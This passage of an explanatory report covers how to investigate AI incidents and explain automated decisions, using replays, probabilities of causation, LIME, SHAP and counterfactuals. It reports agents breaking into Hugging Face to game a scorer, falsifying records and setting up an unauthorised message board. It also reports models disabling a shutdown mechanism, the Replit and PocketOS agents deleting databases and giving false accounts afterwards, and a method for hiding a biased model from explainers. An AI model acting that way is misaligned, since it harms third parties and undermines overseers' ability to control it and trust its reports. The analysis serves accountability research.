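To find the step where an agent went wrong, Shah keeps everything before a given step the same, has the agent make that step's decision again many times, and lets it continue each time. Repeating an early, harmless step also gives the agent another chance at every later one, so the harmless step seems to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. In the refund case, that step is the decision to refund, because the agent almost always issues the money after making it. The method found the right step in a small artificial test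 with a known answer, which is a much easier problem than a real incident.

A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations partway through a set of computer tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. They then continued each one from the saved copy, using a fixed script instead of a language model to remove one source of variation. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 situations, and when tools failed 20% of the time, they differed in 20. Runs restored from the same saved copy agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved files lacked the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

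The task's final result was the same in all of these runs, so the mismatch might not have changed anyone's conclusion. But an operator can't know that in advance, so before altering anything, it should replay the case unchanged and check the run against the original log step by step.

The replay should also start before the agent first read the wrong record. If the agent had already changed several files because of that record, correcting only the record would leave the agent in a situation that could never have arisen.

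### How likely it is that an outdated record made the difference

Suppose the rental firm's files listed the customer's account as closed, although she had reopened it a month earlier. The firm replays the case 100 times with this outdated record, and the agent deletes her booking 38 times. With the record corrected, it deletes the booking in 2 of 100 replays. (All the numbers are invented.)

The customer wants to know whether she would have had a car if the record had been right. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the relevant quantity the probability of necessity. Given that the suspected cause was present and the harm occurred, it is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without that cause. Under two assumptions, it can be calculated from the two rates:

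probability of necessity = (0.38 − 0.02) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.95

Out of 100 runs with the outdated record, 38 would end in a deletion. In 2 of those 38, the agent would have deleted the booking even with a correct record. The other 36, about 95% of the deletions, depended on the mistake.

Using these rates to explain the incident assumes that the replays match the original conditions. If the supplier has since updated the model, the rates describe the new version, and the rate at the time of the incident could have been higher or lower.

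The other assumption is that the outdated record never prevents a deletion. It might, for instance, if the word "closed" sometimes led the agent to stop and ask a member of staff. Then some of the deletions that happen with a correct record would not have happened with the outdated one, so fewer than 2 of the 38 would have happened anyway. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption the formula gives the minimum probability, which here is 95%, so the firm can drop the assumption and say "at least 95%".

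A hundred replays is also a fairly small sample. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 48% for the first rate and about 0.5% to 7% for the second. Even at the least favourable end of each interval, the probability of necessity is about 76%.

Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held someone responsible when exposure to a cause more than doubled the risk of harm. Doubling the risk corresponds to a probability of necessity of at least 50%, which fits the usual civil standard of "more probable than not". The outdated record made a deletion 19 times as likely, so it would easily meet that standard.

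The firm could therefore write: "Our records wrongly listed your account as closed. We re-ran the situation 100 times with that mistake, and the system deleted your booking 38 times. With the mistake corrected, it deleted the booking twice in 100 runs. The system would very probably have kept your booking if our records had been right."

It could not write that the record was 95% to blame, because the calculation doesn't divide up blame. It also could not write that an outdated record usually leads to a deletion, since the booking survived in 62 of the 100 replays. Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency is a separate measure of the chance that the mistake would have caused a deletion in a case that would otherwise have gone well. Here it is (0.38 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98, or about 37%. The difference between the two figures could explain why other customers with outdated records kept their bookings.

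### Trigger, design and organisation

Now suppose the firm takes away the agent's permission to delete bookings and replays the case with the outdated record back in place. The number of deletions falls to 0 in 100. By the same formula, the probability that the permission was necessary for the harm is 100%. This doesn't conflict with the 95% for the record, because the deletion needed both.

Shah shows how to split the credit for a failure between two steps that cause it only in combination, and in a test case the method gave them nearly equal shares. Engineers may find such shares useful in deciding what to fix. The customer is better served by hearing about both causes, because they are different kinds of failing:

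- The trigger is the event that set off the harm on that occasion, such as the outdated record.
- The design cause is the feature of the system that let the trigger do so much damage, such as the agent's ability to delete a booking without asking anyone.
- The organisational cause is the decision or habit that put that feature there or left it in place. Perhaps a manager had switched off staff approval to save time, and nobody had the job of keeping records up to date.

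At PocketOS, the trigger was a mismatch in login credentials. The design causes included the agent's power to delete a storage volume and the presence of backups on that volume. To find the organisational cause, an investigator would have to ask who allowed those arrangements and what they knew about the risk. Replays can't show this, so the evidence has to come from emails, contracts, budgets and interviews.

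Operators have an incentive to stop an investigation at the immediate trigger, such as an outdated record, because it sounds like bad luck. But requiring approval for deletions protects every customer, not only the one whose record is corrected. Since investigators could trace causes back indefinitely, a sensible place to stop is at decisions that the operator could have made differently and can still change.

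### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

Replays can show which facts affected an agent's behaviour, but they show its goals less directly, because many motives can lead to the same act. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes a mistake, in which a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly goes against the user's intentions. In one case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. *Model Incrimination* likewise holds that bad behaviour alone doesn't establish bad intent, and begins its investigations by listing possible explanations. An agent's chain of thought is a good place to look for them.

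The largest attempt so far to establish agents' motives from their written reasoning followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Its analysts could count roughly 17,600 actions by the intruders, but they had no way to learn why the agents had broken in, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

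OpenAI let three outsiders examine those records. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought and about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis.

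About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unknowingly received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Early reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

That conclusion rests partly on an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Based on their written reasoning, 97 were classified as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. When each agent was assigned one primary motive, it was the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications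 closely.

The agents also wrote that OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, but it made no such check. Like the nurse with the misprinted label, they acted on something false. The nurse, however, had no idea she was doing anything wrong, while many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. Very few held back for that reason.

The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Wijk and colleagues set out themselves:

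- More than 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The examples that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.
- Nobody could read that much text in six days, so AI agents did most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not be sure that it never misled them.
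- The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either.

The last of these matters most for any claim about motives, because without the model nobody could remove an agent's belief about the scorer and see whether the agent still joined the attack. The investigation therefore establishes what the agents wrote before and while they acted, which is better evidence than an account requested afterwards, but not that the motives they wrote down caused them to attack. "Most of the agents wrote that they wanted information about the scorer" is well supported, while "they attacked because of the scorer" is a reasonable but untested inference.

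The investigators' understanding also changed as they got more data. On their first two visits they had at most about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They didn't learn that agents had successfully falsified records until the third visit, when they had data on nearly all of the activity. If they had published after the first two days, as originally planned, they would have missed this.

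Their report gives some information about deeper causes. The hacking test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into as instructed, which drives agents to look for ways to cheat. A few days before the attack, agents' activity had already caused an outage and a security investigation, and OpenAI paused some tests. It approved a restart on 7 July. The questions the investigators had agreed to answer did not include whether that decision was reasonable.

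### Who should investigate

Before this investigation began, METR had set out what a proper one would involve. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators should ask which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would deal with the cause. To find out, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

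By that standard, the August investigation was partial. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and interviews but no access to the main model, and the terms of their work excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Critics of those terms argued that three people were too few, that the dates left out earlier incidents and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and that using one of the models involved to analyse the evidence would fail badly if that model were scheming. Some refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and decides whether the same people get access next time. These critics want something closer to an air accident inquiry, with compulsory access and no editing by the company.

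To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them far more data than it had at first. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But one of the noted gaps is how the main model was trained and used, which is where an investigator would look for the root cause. The critics are right that this arrangement depends on the company's goodwill. Still, the investigators' findings about what the agents wrote are much better evidence than a statement from OpenAI alone would have been.

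The terms also left out the extent of the security breach. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents downloaded private datasets and got into private repositories, but they don't identify the owners. A Hugging Face user couldn't learn from the report whether the agents had accessed her files, which is probably the first thing she would ask.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The rental firm can similarly tell its customer on the first day that its AI agent deleted her booking, that the mistake was not hers, that the firm doesn't yet know the cause, and how it will get her a car. It can send her the results of the replays when it has them.

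## Explaining a score or a classification

A scoring model is much easier to rerun than the car rental firm's agent. The same data normally produce the same score, so an investigator can change one fact and see the effect in a single run instead of a hundred. But a fraud model may use hundreds of facts, too many to test in every combination or list in a letter.

Three post hoc methods are meant to explain a model's score or classification. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behavior around one case, SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and a counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, meaning they give each input a share of the model's output.

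### Two flags and four possible scores

Suppose a benefits agency's model scores claimants using only two flags on their records, a missed appointment and a second address. The agency stops payments to anyone who scores 50 or more.

| Flags on the record | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Continues |
| Missed appointment only | 20 | Continues |
| Second address only | 30 | Continues |
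| Both | 80 | Stops |

One claimant has both flags, so her payment stops. She did miss an appointment, but she has never had a second address. A clerk copied one onto her record from someone else's file.

On their own, the flags add 10 and 20 points. Together they add 70, so 40 of those points come from the combination. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is why the three methods give different results for her.

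### How LIME fits a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply close to one case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. LIME works in four steps:

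1. It makes altered copies of the case, for example by switching some flags off.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original. The usual weight is exp(−distance² ÷ width²), where somebody has to choose the width.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted scores.

The fitted formula, *g*, is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

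sum over the copies of [weight × (model's score − *g*'s score)²] + penalty for complexity

The penalty keeps the formula short, for instance by limiting how many inputs it can mention.

In the claimant's case only four copies are possible, including the original. If LIME uses each equally often and the width is very large, all four have about the same weight. The best formula is then 0, plus 30 for the missed appointment, plus 40 for the second address. It gives her a score of 70, which is 10 too low. If the width is very small, the copy with neither flag has almost no weight, and the formula becomes −30, plus 50 for the appointment, plus 60 for the address. It gives her the right score and correctly predicts the score if either flag alone is removed, but it gives a claimant with no flags −30 instead of 10.

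So LIME can value the address at 40 points or 60, depending on a setting that the claimant will never see, and both figures would be correctly calculated. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a formula of this kind may not describe a model faithfully if the model is far from a straight line even close to the case. They suggested measuring and reporting how well the formula fits, and an operator that relies on LIME should do at least that.

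### How SHAP divides the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the claimant's score and a baseline score. SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the claimant's values one at a time, and measures the change in score each time. It then averages each input's effect over every possible order of switching.

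For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the Shapley value is:

sum over every group S without *i* of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [score(S and *i*) − score(S)]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and score(S) is the model's output when that group has the claimant's values and all other inputs have baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

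With two flags there are two orders, and each counts for half. The baseline here is a claimant with no flags:

| Order | Appointment adds | Address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, then address | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| Address, then appointment | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 30 | 40 |

The values add up to 70, the gap between her score and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares plus the baseline equal the score, an input missing from the case gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that a particular choice of weights turns LIME's fitting procedure into SHAP by forcing the formula to match both the baseline score and the actual score.

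These properties leave the choice of baseline open. If the agency compares the claimant with someone who already has a second address, the baseline score is 30. The two records then differ only in the appointment, so the appointment now gets 50 points and the address gets 0.

In practice, SHAP software usually averages over a comparison group of real people. Suppose some people in the group have a second address and the rest have no flags. If more than one person in six has a second address, the appointment will rank above the address. An agency could therefore name either flag as the bigger factor, without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to compare her with.

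*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a reporting checklist, stresses that most attributions are relative to such a reference group. They describe causal effects only under further assumptions, which people rarely state. The address shows how much an attribution can differ from a causal effect, since its attribution is zero but deleting it would cut her score from 80 to 20.

Exact SHAP values are also often impractical to compute, because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each added input and passes a billion at 30. General-purpose versions therefore estimate the values from a random sample of groups.

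### How a counterfactual search finds the smallest change

The EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual explanation may satisfy the GDPR. The method comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which sets out a search for an altered case that gets a different result while staying as close as possible to the real one. The search minimises:

λ × (score of the altered case − target score)² + distance from the real case

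The number λ sets how much weight the software gives to reaching the target, and the software raises it until the altered case comes close enough to that target. To measure distance, the software divides the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation), then adds up the results. Without this division, a €100 change in income would count as larger than a ten-year change in age. This measure also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to put into a sentence.

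The claimant needs a score below 50. Removing the appointment flag gives 30 and removing the address flag gives 20, so removing both is a larger change than necessary. The search therefore has two equally small answers. The standard measure of distance can't rank them, because it divides each change by the flag's median absolute deviation, which is zero when most claimants lack the flag, so somebody has to decide how much each change should count.

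A designer might reasonably count a change of address as the larger change, because moving house is harder than attending an appointment. The search would then always return the appointment, and the agency would write, "If you had not missed your appointment, your payment would have continued." That is true, but it hides the agency's mistake, and the claimant may well conclude that she alone was at fault.

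Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why this happens. Researchers have mostly designed counterfactual searches for recourse, helping people get a better decision next time, so the searches favour things that people can change. Someone contesting a past decision usually needs to know about things they can't change, such as a protected characteristic that should never have counted. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records or its calculations overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio and she knew her real one. They recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are correct, which would have let the claimant spot the address at once.

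Checking for discrimination takes more work because characteristics have to be tested in combination as well as one at a time. A model might reject a woman who would have been accepted as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test. Huang and Grote would let affected people put their own what-if questions to the model, with a caseworker to help them choose, so that the organisation doesn't decide which results they see. The number of questions would have to be limited, since someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or work out private information.

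### What is enough to overturn the decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) asks what evidence should make an organisation reverse a decision by its own standards. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. Even if common sense is right that this is absurd, it proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. Most models are wrong about some cases, and this one may still be right about hers.

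A wrong input is much stronger evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a model decides correctly from the data it receives, and a person shows that her true data would produce a different decision, the original decision was incorrect. The claimant can show that the address isn't hers and that her score without it is 20, so the agency could contest her claim only by questioning whether its own model decides correctly.

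They also recommend looking at two other kinds of evidence. One is information the model never considers, such as a hospital letter showing why the claimant missed her appointment. The other is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the agency trains 100 versions of its model that differ only in arbitrary technical choices, and 70 would stop a payment while 30 would not. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 versions are wrong, so the chance that the agency's own version is wrong is at least 30%, unless the agency has grounds to prefer it. This calculation assumes accurate data, so the agency would have to correct the address first.

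The figures from LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search describe how the flags produced the score. They don't show that stopping the payment was right, and calling them the system's reasons would not change that. They also can't show whether a missed appointment is good evidence of fraud, why the threshold is 50, or whether the agency should have asked her about the address before cutting off her money. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that people can't contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded.

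### When a readable model makes all three unnecessary

The four-row table of scores contains everything the three methods showed about the claimant, and it is easier to follow than any of them. As Lundberg and Lee put it, the "best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." An agency with a model like this should send her the table and tell her which flags are on her record.

Post hoc methods are unnecessary if the model that made the decision is interpretable, so that people can follow it from the facts of the case to the result. A simple model that the agency trains after the incident to imitate a complicated one is just another post hoc explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even a simple type of formula can be unreadable if hundreds of inputs contribute significantly to the result.

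Babic and colleagues approve of interpretable models in principle but note that it can be hard to find one that performs as well as a complex model, especially for text and images, and that in some cases none may exist. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) more ambitiously proposes that developers build interpretability into language models during training. It argues that ordinary training does nothing to tie a model's predictions to variables that an explanation could use, so post hoc methods may succeed but aren't guaranteed to.

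A benefits agency that works from a table of recorded facts has a good chance of finding a readable model that is accurate enough, and should have to show that it looked for one. It has to do this before anything goes wrong, because a model adopted later can't explain a decision that an earlier model made. A readable model would also have stopped this payment, but the claimant would have seen "second address" in the explanation and known that it was wrong.

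### Why the methods disagree

Researchers have known for years that these methods are unstable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined the uncertainty that LIME introduces by sampling altered copies at random. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they came across conflicting explanations in their everyday work.

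More recent studies show that the way an organisation records its data can also change the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an example in which the data contained people's exact ages and age was the most important input, with a weight of 0.99. Sorting the ages into 12 bands cut the weight to 0.37 and moved age to fifth place.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how much of this effect is random variation and whether LIME has the same problem. Patel trained a model on American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then explained its predictions for the same 120 people, with their ages given either exactly or in three, five or ten bands, drawn in two ways. Patel also reran each method with nothing altered to measure how much the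 results varied by chance.

SHAP's figure for age changed by more than this chance variation in all six banded versions, while LIME's did so in only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. Depending on the version, SHAP's figure for age changed a lot for 45% to 94% of people, even though the model's prediction about them stayed the same. But the inputs' order of importance hardly changed, and the top three were typically identical.

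It therefore seems safer to tell someone which factors mattered most than how many points each was worth, though even the order can change, as the fall from first place to fifth shows. Patel also cautions that banding changes the data the model receives, so some of the movement reflects a real difference in that data.

Rankings are least reliable when inputs carry much of the same information, as income and the ratio of debt to income do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another run on the same data may produce one that relies mainly on the ratio. The ranking then has to change between the two models, misdescribe one of them, or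 declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP values and report any ties. That would suit a lender describing what generally matters in its lending. It is wrong after an incident, because only one model stopped the claimant's payment and the average would mostly describe models that never scored her.

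### How to make a biased model look fair

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could fool LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model on altered copies of a person's record, which often look unlike any real record. The developer can add a detector that recognises such copies and sends them to a harmless model, so the explanation describes that model while the biased one still handles real applicants.

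The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that the trick worked on predictions of income and of reoffending with little loss of accuracy. Related research found that publishing a model's predictions doesn't prevent such deception if auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the reoffending experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias better. Using them makes the trick harder, but a developer who knew which combination an auditor used could presumably adapt to it.

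A developer may not even need a detector. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* warns that a vendor could make a protected characteristic such as age seem unimportant by sorting it into convenient bands, without retraining the model and with little effect on its predictions. This would be hard to prove, because sorting ages into bands is normal practice.

An investigator can reduce the risk by testing realistic records on the live system. For example, the claimant's own record with the false address removed still describes a real person, so a detector is less likely to recognise it as a test.

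### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers any method that, like SHAP, is both complete and linear. "Complete" here means that the shares add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, which is different from its meaning in the ranking theorem. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect.

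For models as flexible as neural networks, these shares alone aren't a reliable way to predict what will happen if an input changes slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method of making that prediction from the shares is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Increasing an input with a positive share may not raise the score, and an input with a share of zero may still affect it. This is because the shares also depend on how the model treats the baseline cases, which may be nothing like the person in question.

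This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to simple models such as linear ones. But the methods also often failed in tests on eight standard datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer, then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion for more kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. A SHAP explanation of one decision by a decision tree is uninformative if the tree could be of any depth, but informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow. An ordinary counterfactual has the same weakness. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest possible is more informative, because any case closer to the real one than the counterfactual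 must receive the same decision as the real one, but practical search software doesn't guarantee this. Collecting any fixed number of ordinary explanations doesn't solve the problem.

These theorems cast doubt on advice such as "reduce your debts and we will approve you", which predicts how the model will treat a case that nobody has run. After an incident, the statement that matters is usually one like "the claimant scores 20 without the false address". The theorems don't undermine that statement, because the agency can establish it by running the model on her corrected record.

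### Where LIME and SHAP are still useful

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that critics expect too much of these methods, since scientists also learn a great deal from simplified models that are literally false. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the system. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs.

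The methods are also good at finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. This was enough to show that the program would fail elsewhere, even without an exact weight for the word. Günther and colleagues accept uses like this, where an occasional misleading explanation does little damage.

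In each of these cases an expert could check the explanation against something else, such as the X-ray or the messages, but the claimant usually can't. The agency's investigators can still use LIME or SHAP privately to decide which of several hundred inputs to look at first. They should then check those inputs against the claimant's real circumstances, rerun the model with any errors corrected, and base their explanation on the reruns.

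### What each method entitles an explainer to write

| Method | Warranted | Not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | "When we tested altered versions of your record, both flags raised your score, and the second address raised it more." | "The second address was worth 60 of your 80 points." |
| SHAP, with a no-flag baseline | "You scored 70 points more than someone with no flags. Our method assigns 30 of those points to the missed appointment and 40 to the second address." | "Without the second address, your score would have been 40 points lower." (It would have been 60 points lower.) |
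| Counterfactual search | "Without the missed appointment on your record, you would have scored 30 and we would have continued your payment." | "We stopped your payment because you missed an appointment." (That flag alone scores only 20.) |
| Readable model | "A missed appointment alone scores 20, a second address alone scores 30, and both together score 80. We stop payments at 50." | "The score shows that we were right to stop your payment." |
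| Rerun on the corrected record | "The second address on your record was our mistake. Without it you score 20, and we would not have stopped your payment." | "Your missed appointment made no difference." |

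## When the AI system is asked to explain itself

A language model, unlike a fraud score that stops a payment, can be asked why it produced an output or took an action. The text it writes in reply, usually within seconds, is called a self-explanation. It is fluent and often apologetic, and an operator under pressure may be tempted to forward it to the people affected. Three well-known cases show why that is risky.

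### What three systems wrote

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Despite a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". According to Tom's Hardware, it also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, scored the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

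In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin said the agent had also told him that a rollback, which returns software and data to an earlier saved state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, so if Lemkin had passed on the agent's answer, he would have wrongly told people that their records were gone.

After PocketOS lost its data on 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, asked the AI agent what had happened and called its reply a "confession". Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* printed a long extract. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a test version of the software. It added that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had been trying to fix mismatched credentials.

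Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts on his social network, X. In August 2025 X briefly suspended its account, and users asked Grok why. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists reasons Grok gave, including its statements about Gaza, technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct and wrong answers that users had flagged. Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory answers. In one, according to NDTV, Grok wrote that X had never suspended it and that a screenshot of the suspension was fake.

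These replies mix three kinds of statement, which need different treatment:

| System | Facts that records can confirm or refute | Claims about motive | Apology or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | It changed live data during a freeze (true). Nobody could restore the data (false). | It panicked. | "A catastrophic failure on my part" |
| PocketOS's agent | Nobody had asked for a deletion. It had not read the cloud supplier's documentation. | It guessed that only the test version was at risk, and wanted to fix the credentials. | "I violated every principle I was given" |
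| Grok | X had never suspended it (false). An update in July had loosened its filters. | X acted because of its posts about Gaza, or because users had flagged its answers. | "Musk and xAI are censoring me" |

Some claims about motive include a checkable fact. For example, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. The logs can show whether the queries came back empty just before the deletion, but not whether anything like panic followed.

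Grok's claims have a different problem, because they are about X's motives. Even a model that could describe its own workings perfectly couldn't have explained why X suspended its account, unless the reason was in its training data or in text it had been given. Musk said that Grok didn't know the reason.

An apology isn't evidence about the cause, and it can draw attention away from the people involved. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports Crane's account of the deletion. The agent found an API token in an unrelated file. An API token is a digital key that lets software give commands to another service. Railway, the cloud supplier, then carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Neither fact appears in the published extract from the confession. A car rental customer who read only the confession would blame the agent and not learn about two weaknesses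 that people could fix.

The agent may also have confessed to too much. The rule it quoted bans destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted the data through Railway's API. It reasonably argued that this was far worse than anything named in the rule. Still, its statement that "I violated every principle" doesn't establish that it broke the rule, and judging that would require reading all its instructions.

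### Why the answer can be wrong

A model explains its own actions the way it writes any other text, by predicting what should come next in the conversation. Because models learn from a great deal of human writing, a likely answer to "Why did you delete our database?" is what a person who had deleted it would write, such as that they panicked, guessed or were careless.

How the question is asked also matters, because a user who asks an agent to score a catastrophe has already told it that there was one. Models can also be sycophantic, meaning they tend to write what the user seems to want to hear. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives sycophancy as one reason a coherent self-explanation may still mislead.

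Sarkar (2024) makes a more radical objection in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again without inspecting the training data, weights or internal activity that produced the answer. If it has no access to that information, its explanation can't reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still just more output. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

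Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, but its confirmation was no more reliable than its original answer.

Much of Sarkar's argument depends on its "if", because a model does have information about its earlier work to draw on. It can reread its earlier text, which for an agent may include its plan, its commands and their results. In most current language models, the internal states computed for each word also depend only on the text up to that word, so the states behind an earlier answer are still available, or can be recomputed, when the model writes the explanation.

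A model that can use information about its internal states may not report it accurately. Developers can easily reward explanations that people find convincing, but accurate reports are much harder to reward because they are hard to check. Some products also shorten long sessions or discard old reasoning, and a supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks. The new model would then have to explain another model's actions from whatever text remained.

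### Tests of introspection

Researchers have tested whether models can detect anything about their own internal states. In a method called concept injection, they find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, add it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and ask the model whether it detects anything. They know which concept they added, so they can check the model's answer.

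*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such tests that current models have "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), these two models detected the injected concept about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when none had been injected.

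That is evidence against the view that a model can never report on its internal states. It is little help to an investigator, though, because even these models missed about four in five injections, and the setting was artificial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes later experiments in which models detected something unusual but often made up what it was. An agent explaining an incident could likewise report correctly that something had gone wrong but make up the reason.

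### Asking what would have changed the decision

If a language model made the decision, the operator could ask it for a counterfactual explanation instead of running a search. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works.

The researchers used three prediction tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four inputs, so they could get a model's prediction for every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. They then asked seven models to change each case so that the prediction would flip, and checked the answers against the full set of predictions.

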